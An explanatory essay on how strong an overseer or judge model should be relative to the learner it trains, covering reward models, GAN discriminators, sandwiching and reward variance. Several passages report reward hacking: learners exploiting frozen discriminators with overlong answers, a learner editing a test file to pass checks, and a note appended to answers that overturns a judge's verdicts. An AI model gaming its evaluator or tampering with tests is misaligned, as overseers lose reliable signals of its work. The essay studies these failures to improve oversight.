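# How strong should an overseer model be relative to the model it trains?

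## The overseer, the learner and what a strength gap measures

In much of machine learning, one model now grades another. An overseer, or evaluator, is any model whose scores, verdicts or labels determine how a second model, the learner, changes during training. Chatbots get much of their behaviour this way. A company collects human judgements of some answers, trains a model to predict those judgements, and uses it to score the chatbot's answers during training, which are far too numerous for people to read. Some image generators, mathematical reasoners and small copies of large models also learn from overseers. The overseer can be larger than the learner, smaller, or the same model with a different prompt. How strong it should be relative to the learner matters in practice because stronger overseers cost more to run, and for safety because people may one day have to train systems more capable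 than any overseer they trust.

### The training loop

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a prompt into probabilities for the next piece of text. Training changes these numbers. In reinforcement learning, the learner writes several answers to a prompt, and an evaluator gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. The training program then calculates how to change each parameter slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This list of changes is the gradient. The program takes a small step along it and repeats the process with a new prompt. Methods that work this way are called policy gradient methods, because researchers call the learner a "policy".

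The update depends on how an answer compares with what the learner usually produces. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the advantage of an action as its benefit over the average action in the same situation. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the first answer has an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25 each, and the update makes the first answer more likely. If all four answers score the same, whether 0 or 0.9, every advantage is zero and the learner gets nothing from that prompt.

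The reward is usually a stand-in. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) separates the true reward, to which the trainers have no access, from the proxy reward that training actually maximises. To limit the harm from errors in the proxy, many training runs subtract a penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the goal as

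$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \,\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the evaluator's score, π is the learner, and π_ref is a saved copy of the learner, usually from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the learner's probabilities have drifted from the copy's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift. Some recent systems leave the penalty out.

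Evaluators play different roles in this loop. A reward model is trained on preferences or labels to give any answer a numerical score. A judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade answers, and its grade is the reward. A verifier estimates only whether a proposed solution is correct. A value critic predicts the reward the learner will get but doesn't set it. The program subtracts this prediction from the actual reward to reduce noise. A discriminator trains alongside the learner and tries to tell the learner's outputs from real examples, as in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where the learner is often an image generator. A teacher supplies answers, or its own probabilities for each next word, for the learner to copy.

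### Two opposite worries

One worry is that an evaluator far stronger than the learner will cause gradient starvation, in which the learner barely improves because the evaluator's scores do not separate the learner's current outputs. A concert pianist who marks beginners out of ten, for example, might give every one of them a 1. Some theory supports this worry. A perfect discriminator can leave a GAN's generator with no gradient, and low reward variance (little spread in the scores across a learner's likely answers) can slow training with a reward model. But the pianist might also hear a difference between two beginners that a fellow pupil would miss. A stronger evaluator therefore does not necessarily give flatter scores, and it would take evidence to show that greater strength has this effect.

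The other worry is that the evaluator may be weaker than the learner. Training favours whatever scores well, including answers the evaluator overrates. In reward hacking, such answers keep raising the score while true quality stalls or falls. Here too, what matters may be the evaluator's own skill rather than its distance from the learner, since a judge that overrates long answers can be exploited by weaker and stronger learners alike. Detecting reward hacking requires a gold reward, a trusted measure of quality kept separate from the training score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a set-up in which a large reward model provides the gold reward in place of people.

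Both worries are hypotheses about a gap, and testing them requires a unit in which to measure it.

### What "stronger" can mean

Parameter count is the easiest measure of a model's strength to look up, but it is only a rough guide to grading ability. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested eleven open models as judges on five sets of human-labelled comparisons. With the same plain prompt, Llama 3.1 agreed with people 65.0% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 85.2% at 70 billion. But Qwen 2.5 did slightly worse at 72 billion (79.4%) than at 14 billion (81.5%), and Gemma 2, with only 9 billion parameters, did better (80.8%) than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

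More time to reason can strengthen a model as much as an increase in size. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, where the task is to pick the correct answer out of two. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 65.6% when it had to answer at once and 84.0% with a reasoning budget of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning. With its reasoning budget, the small model took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop.

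Another measure is how accurately a model solves the task itself, but this can depend heavily on how unfinished questions are scored. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 84.0% when they counted only the questions it finished and 62.6% when they counted unfinished ones as wrong.

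But an overseer's job is to check answers, and different statistics measure how well it does this. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. AUC ("area under the curve") combines the two into the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect overseer has an AUC of 1.

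A learner can exploit an overseer's false positives, which can be very common. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about perovskite solar cells, Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of wrong answers when it had no reference answer. It marked 62.1% of the tested models' answers as correct, but only 20.4% were. The larger Qwen3-14B accepted fewer wrong answers (45.7%), but it also rejected more right ones, and its chance-corrected agreement with the truth was slightly lower (0.087 against 0.112).

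The evidence on whether good solvers make good checkers seems mixed. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two abilities for most models. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found a strong link at the level of individual questions: Llama 3.3 70B had an agreement score of 0.62 with human markers on questions it could answer itself and 0.21 on those it could not. Chen and colleagues have an account that fits both findings. A judge without a reference must in effect work out its own answer and compare, so its solving ability limits how well it can check, but it may still check less well than that limit allows. For example, the small model MiMo-7B solved 42% of the GPQA questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but had an AUC of 0.47 as a judge of other answers, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

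Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, measure strength by who beats whom. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game and give the overseer's chance of winning as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{overseen}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

so that an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. The ratings in this formula are for the particular game, and they can part company with a general rating. Engels and colleagues model skill at a game as flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rising, then flat again once there is nothing left to master. Two flawless players of noughts and crosses may be hundreds of points apart in general ability and dead level at the board.

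An evaluator's accuracy also depends on what it gets to see. Kev-4B, another small judge in Subramanian's study, went from 66.6% to 88.0% on JudgeBench when it had a reference answer. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 79.4% with a reference, the same score as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with the plain prompt and no reference. In both studies a stronger model had written the references (GPT-5.6 in one, GPT-4o in the other), so the small judges were partly relying on that model's ability. Krumdick and colleagues used references written by people, and Llama 3.3 70B's agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.72 on the questions it could not answer.

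A reference helps most where there is one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on right and on wrong items) was 0.645 with nothing to consult and 0.919 with the reference answer. When the task was to check sentences against an article, the judge scored 0.769 with the article alone. Adding a reference lowered this to about 0.62, because the judge began to mark correct sentences as errors.

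Average accuracy also doesn't measure how easily an evaluator can be persuaded to change its verdict. Two of Subramanian's judges, Mercury-Decide and d1, had similar accuracy on JudgeBench, at 79.7% and 77.6%. When Subramanian added a note to the evaluator at the end of the wrong answer, it overturned 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts and 4.2% of d1's. For an overseer whose learner is under pressure to score well, that difference could matter more than the two points of accuracy.

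### A small judge with the answer key

An invented example puts numbers on the disagreement. A learner answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and gets 500 right. A large judge can solve 70% of such questions and a small judge 30%. Chen and colleagues give a formula for this case. If a judge solves a share c of questions with k options, accepts an answer only when it matches its own, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options, then its true-positive rate is c, its false-positive rate is (1 − c)/(k − 1), and

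$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

If the small judge has the answer key, it no longer has to solve the problems, only compare answers with the key. Suppose it gets 5% of these comparisons wrong.

| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 500) | Wrong answers accepted (of 500) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, no key | 350 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Small, no key | 150 | 117 | 0.53 |
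| Small, with key | 475 | 25 | 0.95 |

The large judge scores 20 points above the learner at solving problems and the small judge scores 20 points below, but the small judge with the key is the best of the three at checking answers. The large judge's AUC is also an overestimate, because models with similar training tend to choose the same wrong option. If its mistakes always coincided with the learner's, it would accept 150 wrong answers and its AUC would drop to 0.70.

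Something like this happens in real training. Shi and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rank its own answers and then learn from the best and worst of each batch. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, reached 67.5 when it judged unaided and 73.1 with references from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. The learner and judge were the same network in both runs, so the parameter gap was zero.

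### When checking is easier than producing

A weak overseer has a chance of judging a stronger model correctly partly because many tasks are easier to check than to do. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes many trials to solve but almost no effort to check. Wrong units or one bad step can invalidate a long derivation, and an overseer can spot such errors without being able to write the derivation itself. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their formula, which would underrate the judge in them.

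The checker's advantage shrinks when someone is trying to get a bad answer past it, because it has to catch every trick and missing one is enough for a bad answer to get through. Selecting for high scores during training can have much the same effect, even though the learner has no intention of fooling the checker.

### Frozen and co-trained evaluators

The strength gap may change during training. If the evaluator is frozen, the learner can improve and start to write things unlike anything the evaluator was good at grading. A co-trained evaluator is updated during training, so it can keep up with the learner, but it can also pull ahead, which is the traditional fear with discriminators.

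Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared a frozen judge with one regularly retrained on fresh gradings from an expert. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Qwen3-8B itself as the judge and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert whose scores set the standard. They report performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a weak baseline and a strong ceiling that a method closes. The ceiling was training directly on the expert's scores. The frozen judge recovered 8% before the expert's scores began to fall. The retrained judge recovered around 80%, with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings than the ceiling needed. Retraining also made the judge more like the expert, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the judge up to date and how much from making it more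 skilled.

Training on the far stronger model's scores, the ceiling here, raised the stories' marks by 39 points out of 100, so the wide gap did not cause gradient starvation in this case. However, the same expert model gave those marks, and with further training the stories all became much the same.

### Sandwiching

Weak oversight is hard to study because, if the learner is more capable than its overseers, nobody can tell whether the oversight worked. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well the group did. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model trained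 on far more text about illness than most people have read, but which did not reliably use that information to help.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about 5,000-word stories, which they had five minutes to consult. They answered both kinds with or without a chatbot that was often wrong.

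| Accuracy (%) | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

So people could get better answers from a model than it gave by itself, even when they knew less than it did. The test was less demanding than Cotra's proposal. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked, and nobody trained the model on the results. Bowman and colleagues also excluded two of their ten participants, who did too well unaided to count as weaker than the model. Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment follows the same pattern with models in all the roles, although their expert supplies feedback during training, which Cotra wanted to rule out.

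In the comments on the post, Cotra granted that the sandwiching problem might be hard to solve without conceptual progress, but thought that trying to solve it could prompt that progress. One commenter said that business owners who know what they want but not the law have faced a version of this problem for centuries with lawyers who know the law but not what the owners want, and knew of no good solution in practice. Sandwiching can't test whether a method works on models that surpass every expert, because it needs someone more capable than the model to judge the result. Cotra hopes that methods that succeed in sandwiching will keep working on those models.

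## Why a perfect discriminator stops teaching a generator

The strongest mathematical support for the worry that an overseer can be too good for its learner comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an output such as an image. The discriminator estimates the probability, D(x), that an image x is real.

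### The objective and the best possible discriminator

Both networks train on the same quantity:

$$L(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here p is the distribution of real images and G(z) is a generated image. Updates to the discriminator raise L by pushing D towards 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones. Updates to the generator lower L by making its images score higher.

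For any fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Write p(x) for how common an image is in the real data and q(x) for how common it is in the generator's output. That image contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to L. The slope of this expression in D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

If an image is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the optimal discriminator gives it a 0.75 probability of being real. If the generator matches the data exactly, every image gets 0.5.

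Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, puts this formula back into L and gets

$$L(D^*,G)=2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)-2\log 2$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2, and equals ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m). It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no outputs in common. So a generator that lowers L against the best discriminator brings its distribution closer to the real one. Yet training the discriminator as far as possible before each generator update fails in practice, even though this result suggests it should work. The generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explain why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

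### Why the slope disappears

Training updates the generator using the slope of D's score rather than the score itself. The training program calculates how D's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then how each pixel would change with each of the generator's parameters, and multiplies the two. If every image close to the generated one gets the same score, the slope is zero and the parameters don't change, however low the score is.

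A perfect discriminator is flat at the generated images. Suppose that a gap of width δ separates the real images from those the generator can produce (its support). Arjovsky and Bottou construct a discriminator that equals 1 everywhere within δ/3 of the real images and 0 everywhere within δ/3 of the generated ones. It makes no mistakes, and it is flat around every image, real or generated. Any other smooth discriminator that gives a generated image exactly 0 is also flat at that image, because 0 is the lowest value a discriminator can output and a smooth function is level at its minimum.

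Even a good generator's images are almost certain not to coincide with real ones, because images have so many dimensions. Weng gives the example of a generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image of 64 by 64, or 4,096, pixels. However the network transforms them, 100 numbers can trace out only a thin sheet in the space of all possible 4,096-pixel images. Real images seem to lie on a thin sheet too, because most arrangements of pixels don't look like anything. Two such sheets barely meet, much as two curves scribbled on paper cross at a few points but don't run along each other. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator still exists when the sheets cross, and that it is flat almost everywhere on both. This holds unless the sheets line up exactly somewhere, and a tiny random shift is enough to destroy that alignment.

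### Two points on a line

The problem arises even when the data are single numbers. Suppose every real item is 0 and the generator always produces θ. If θ is not 0, the average of the real and generated distributions gives each of the two points a probability of ½. Each KL term is then log(1/½) = log 2, so their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is also log 2. (Weng does the same calculation for two parallel line segments.) The divergence is the same for θ = 0.001 and θ = 1,000, and drops to 0 only at θ = 0. A generator that produces 3 therefore gets no indication that 2 would be better than 4.

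The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, instead shrinks steadily in this example as the generator gets closer. It treats each distribution as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Here all the earth travels from θ to 0, so the Wasserstein distance is |θ|.

### The vanishing-gradient theorem and its test

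Real discriminators are never quite perfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou put a limit on the gradient from one that is nearly so. Suppose a discriminator D differs from the perfect D* by less than ε, counting differences in both value and slope. Let M be a limit on how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its parameters. Then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G_\theta(z)))]\big\| < M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

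where θ now stands for the generator's parameters. With ε = 0.1 the gradient is below 0.11M, and with ε = 0.001 it is below about 0.001M.

To test this, they trained a standard image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator from the 25th pass, whose images they call "remarkably good". After 4,000 iterations, the gradient reaching the generator had shrunk to as little as a hundred-thousandth of its original size. Because the generator also learns during ordinary training, the experiment shows how fast a discriminator can pull ahead, but not how often it does.

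Here ε measures how far the discriminator is from perfect, not how much stronger it is than the generator. The generator's ability matters only if it makes real and generated images hard to separate. A very good generator can learn as little from the discriminator as a poor one, because the divergence stays at log 2 however close together the two sheets lie.

### The usual repair and what it costs

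Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed the problem and proposed that the generator lower −log D instead of log(1 − D). Both losses favour images with a higher D, but their slopes differ. Discriminators usually calculate an unbounded score, u, and then convert it into the probability D. The derivative with respect to u is −D for the original loss and −(1 − D) for the alternative. For a generated image with D = 0.001, the original loss passes on 0.1% of the slope of u, and the alternative 99.9%.

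The alternative brings problems of its own. Arjovsky and Bottou show that, with the best discriminator for the current generator, its gradient is that of

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$$

The minus sign means that part of the update pushes the generated images away from the real ones. The KL term penalises unrealistic images heavily but barely penalises the generator for leaving out whole kinds of real image. This fits the common complaint that GAN images look good but lack variety.

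The updates can also be very unstable. Near a perfect discriminator, both D and its slope are close to zero at the generated images. The update divides the slope by D, so small errors in either one can dominate the result. If these errors are independent random noise, each component of the update follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, and averaging more samples doesn't give a steadier answer. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that the independence assumption is too strong, so they repeated the frozen-generator experiment with the new loss. The gradients grew quickly and became noisier, except when the generator had already converged. Using these gradients for updates made the images noticeably worse.

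### Changing the score instead of weakening the discriminator

Arjovsky and Bottou suggest restoring the gradient by adding random noise to the discriminator's input images. The noise makes the two distributions overlap, so the discriminator can no longer separate them perfectly. In the example with two points, noise with standard deviation σ turns each point into a bell curve, and the best discriminator's output at θ is 1/(1 + exp(θ²/2σ²)). When θ equals σ, this output is 0.38, and the original loss still has a large gradient. When θ is five times σ, the output is about four in a million, and the gradient nearly vanishes again. The noise therefore has to be about as wide as the gap between the points, and Arjovsky and Bottou propose reducing it as training goes on.

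A more thorough change is to use a score based on the Wasserstein distance. Trying out every way of moving the earth would take far too long, but the distance has an equivalent form that a network can learn:

$$W(p,q)=\max_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]$$

The function f scores real items as far above generated ones as possible under the Lipschitz condition, which says that the scores of two inputs cannot differ by more than the distance between those inputs. Researchers call the network that learns f a critic. This Wasserstein critic sets the learner's score, unlike the value critic in reinforcement learning.

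In the example with two points and a positive θ, the best critic between them is f(x) = −x. It gives the real item a score of 0 and the generated one a score of −θ, so the difference is θ, the correct distance. The slope at the generated point is −1 whether θ is 1,000 or 0.001. Because f is not a probability, it has no minimum value where it would flatten out, and the limit on its slope keeps it from becoming infinitely steep. Further training brings the critic closer to this line without removing the slope. Accordingly, the default settings that Weng reproduces update the critic five times for every update of the generator.

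A Wasserstein critic can be close to optimal and still give the generator a useful gradient, whereas a near-optimal discriminator trained with the original GAN loss gives it almost none, even though both can separate the same two sets of images perfectly. The form of the score therefore explains vanishing gradients in GANs better than the overseer's strength does. This argument assumes that the critic really obeys the limit on how fast its score can change as the image changes. The original Wasserstein GAN method enforces that limit crudely, by clamping every weight to a small range such as −0.01 to 0.01 after each update, which also restricts the functions the critic can learn.

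### A discriminator that is too weak

A discriminator can also fail by missing differences that matter. Suppose the real data are the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3, all equally common, and the discriminator can use only x and x², which it combines with learned weights. The real numbers have an average of 0, and their squares have an average of 4. A generator that produces only −2 and 2, half the time each, matches both averages. The discriminator can then do no better than chance, so the generator can learn nothing more from it, even though the generator never produces five of the seven numbers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) proves that, for discriminators of this type, guessing 50–50 is the best strategy exactly when the real and generated data have the same averages for the quantities the discriminator uses.

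Larger networks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Arora and colleagues proved in 2017 that a generator producing only a finite set of examples can do almost as well as the real distribution against discriminators with a limited number of parameters. This set has to grow only slightly faster than the number of parameters.

Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only a few kinds of output. The natural remedy is a discriminator good enough to notice the missing variety, but a better discriminator brings back the vanishing gradients, as Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019) point out in *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their survey covers many attempts to balance the generator and discriminator. One common heuristic was to update the generator several times for each discriminator update, but this had limited success and often led to other kinds of instability.

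### What changes when the learner writes text

All of this depends on a gradient that runs from the discriminator's score back through the image to the generator. With text, the gradient can't pass through the output, because a language model picks each word fragment from a list and a small change in the probabilities either changes the pick or doesn't. The language model instead learns by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as its reward.

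Learning now depends on whether the discriminator gives different scores to the learner's own answers. It doesn't matter whether the discriminator is flat around any one answer, because training no longer uses its slope. If every answer scores exactly 0, the learner still learns nothing. But if three answers score 0.001 and a fourth scores 0.004, the scores pick out the best of the four, even though they rate all four as almost certainly not real.

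The effect of this small difference depends on how the system turns it into a reward. If the reward is D, the fourth answer has an advantage of about 0.002 over the average. If the reward is log D, the advantage is about 1.04. Some algorithms also divide the advantages by their standard deviation. Both rewards then give the same result in this example, although dividing by a tiny spread can magnify noise. The theorems about reward models and low reward variance concern this same spread. As Wiliński and colleagues note, the GAN argument for −log D concerns gradients through a differentiable generator, so it doesn't show that log D gives stronger or steadier updates when the learner only receives scores.

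Telling real answers from generated ones is also a different skill from ranking the generated ones. Wiliński and colleagues trained discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, for adult and child audiences. On new prompts, their AUCs were 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. When the discriminators were used to pick the best of 16 answers by the smaller model, a judge model preferred the pick to a random alternative 58.2% of the time, excluding ties. The gain may be modest partly because the smaller model's answers to each prompt were much alike. The child discriminator, which had the higher AUC, was also more useful for picking answers (62.7% against 54.1% for the adult one), so these results show no sign that better separation made the scores less informative.

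### Letting the discriminator fall behind

Several recent systems train language models against a discriminator, and the clearest experiments test what happens when the discriminator stops learning. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that scored the small model's answers against GPT-5-Chat's. In one version, they trained the discriminator on the small model's early answers for two passes through the data, then froze it. After about 300 steps, the small model was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept training alongside the small model, they saw no exploitation over thousands of steps.

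Wiliński and colleagues could see what went wrong because their discriminator is simple. It combines eight features of an answer: its length, five measures of topic, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter model. The discriminator itself has fewer than fifty learned weights for each audience, while the learner, Qwen2.5-3B, has about 3 billion parameters. When they froze the discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. The discriminator's AUC fell to 0.076, meaning it scored the learner's answer above an expert's about 92% of the time. When they refitted the discriminator during training, answers stayed at around 648 tokens and the AUC at around 0.54.

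They also ran both versions without the length feature. The figures below show how often a judge preferred the trained model to the original, excluding ties.

| Learner's starting point | Length feature | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| After imitating the experts | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |
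| After imitating the experts | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Imitation alone scored 79.0%, so training against the frozen discriminator with the length feature undid much of what the learner had gained. But removing that feature from the frozen discriminator helped almost as much as refitting did. The learner did worse because it could exploit a particular error in the discriminator, and a discriminator without such an error hardly needed refitting. Wiliński and colleagues used a single model as judge and caution that it may be biased toward certain styles and lengths.

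### Stopping it from getting ahead

Other systems limit the discriminator's training. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix bugs, write stories and solve arithmetic puzzles. An output earned a reward only if it passed a check, such as a set of software tests. The reward was then the discriminator's estimated probability that the output was a human (or other reference) answer. The generator and discriminator started as copies of the same model. To stop the discriminator from becoming "too strong relative to the generator", the researchers updated it only when its accuracy on the generator's latest outputs fell below 80%.

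The method as a whole worked well. In the puzzle task, the learner could cheat by editing the test file. It cheated on more than 96% of attempts when trained on the check alone, with or without a KL penalty, and on 1% when the discriminator was added. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, which Damani and colleagues suspect happened because the discriminator learned to recognise it once it became common. However, the comparisons in the body of their paper vary the penalty, the discriminator's input and the way the two rewards combine, but not the 80% threshold. Damani and colleagues also say that careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training without eliminating it.

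Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, adapted the timing of discriminator updates while training a model to play chords to a live melody. Rewarding harmony alone led the model to repeat a few safe chords, so they added a reward of −log(1 − D) from a discriminator trained on real chord sequences. For the model's first 200 updates, they updated the discriminator once every five. After that, they updated it only when the average reward from the last three updates exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63, meaning the discriminator rated the model's chords as more likely real than not. The discriminator received 67 updates to the model's 1,000, or about one for every fifteen. By contrast, Wasserstein GANs use five critic updates per generator update.

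Over three training runs, adding the discriminator raised the average share of melody notes that fitted the chord from 0.477 to 0.497. It also raised a measure of variety from 20.9 to 25.5, compared with 27.9 for real accompaniments. The comparison removes the discriminator, so it shows that having one helped but doesn't test the update schedule.

Chi and colleagues come closest to testing the balance between learner and discriminator. Before training the two against each other, they briefly train the learner to imitate the teacher and the discriminator to tell the learner's responses from the teacher's. With both warm-ups, a 7-billion-parameter learner scored 50.8 on chat prompts graded by GPT-4o. Without the learner's warm-up it scored 49.7, a drop Chi and colleagues attribute to the discriminator easily telling learner from teacher early on. Without the discriminator's warm-up it scored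 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from imitation alone. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up therefore hurt more than skipping the learner's, although the differences are small and each warm-up changes more than the balance between the two models.

### What the discriminator sees, and how large it is

Giving a discriminator more information can make it a worse teacher. When Damani and colleagues showed their discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the learner's stories swung between long and short during training. When it saw only summaries of plot, style and tone, training was steadier and the learner earned more reward. When Wu and colleagues showed their discriminator the melody as well as the chords, variety fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and the share of fitting notes fell from 0.497 to 0.467. They suspect that the extra information made it easier to memorise training pairs.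 In both cases the discriminator gained a shortcut for telling real examples from generated ones, based on something the learner didn't need to improve.

These studies hardly test the effect of the discriminator's size. In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to continue transcripts of real meetings. They chose a smaller discriminator, with 3 billion parameters, to save compute and limit the risk that it would dominate. (Prover–verifier training also pairs a small evaluator with a larger learner, but to judge correctness.) The training loss of a 7-billion-parameter discriminator fell faster and much further than that of the smaller one, so the larger one was better at picking out the human continuation from among generated ones.

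That would be expected if a larger discriminator were about to stop giving the learner a useful signal, but also if it were simply better at its job, because the loss doesn't show how far apart the scores of the generated continuations are. Huang and colleagues call the comparison a diagnostic, not a proof. Human evaluators preferred the trained model to one that had only imitated the transcripts in 62% of comparisons for usefulness and 69% for human-likeness. But the trained model had learned from the 3-billion-parameter discriminator, and the paper gives no matching result for a learner trained against the larger one.

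## Accurate rewards that give the learner almost no gradient

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can improve arbitrarily slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that model gives the learner's likely answers nearly the same score. Whether this means an evaluator can be too good for its learner, much as a perfect discriminator is too good for a GAN's generator, depends on why the scores are so close.

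### Accuracy and reward variance

The accuracy of a reward model is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the same order as the true reward does. Only the order counts. Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The symbols y and y′ stand for two answers that the learner π writes independently to the same prompt x. Suppose a learner has three equally likely answers, whose true rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A reward model that gives them 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 has perfect accuracy, but its rewards have a variance of less than a millionth. A reward model that gives them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 orders only one pair in three correctly, but its rewards have a variance of about 0.11, the same as the true rewards.

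The variance of the reward depends on the learner's probabilities, so the same reward model can have high variance for one learner and low variance for another. Doubling every score also quadruples the variance, so reward models can be compared fairly only on a common scale.

### What Razin and colleagues prove

Their main theorem sets a minimum on t, the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount:

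$$t\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is computed over the answers of the learner before training, π₀, and averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the learner's outputs respond to its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to gains in the true reward as well as in the score used for training, and holds for any model that chooses its next token with a softmax. It assumes that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

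The reason is easiest to see in a "tabular" learner, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. The gradient for answer y's number is π(y)(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. The sizes of these terms sum to the average distance between a score and the mean, which can't exceed the square root of the variance. So the gradient is small when the scores are nearly equal, and an answer that the learner almost never writes adds little to it, however high its score. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts, and the learner can't quickly leave the flat region.

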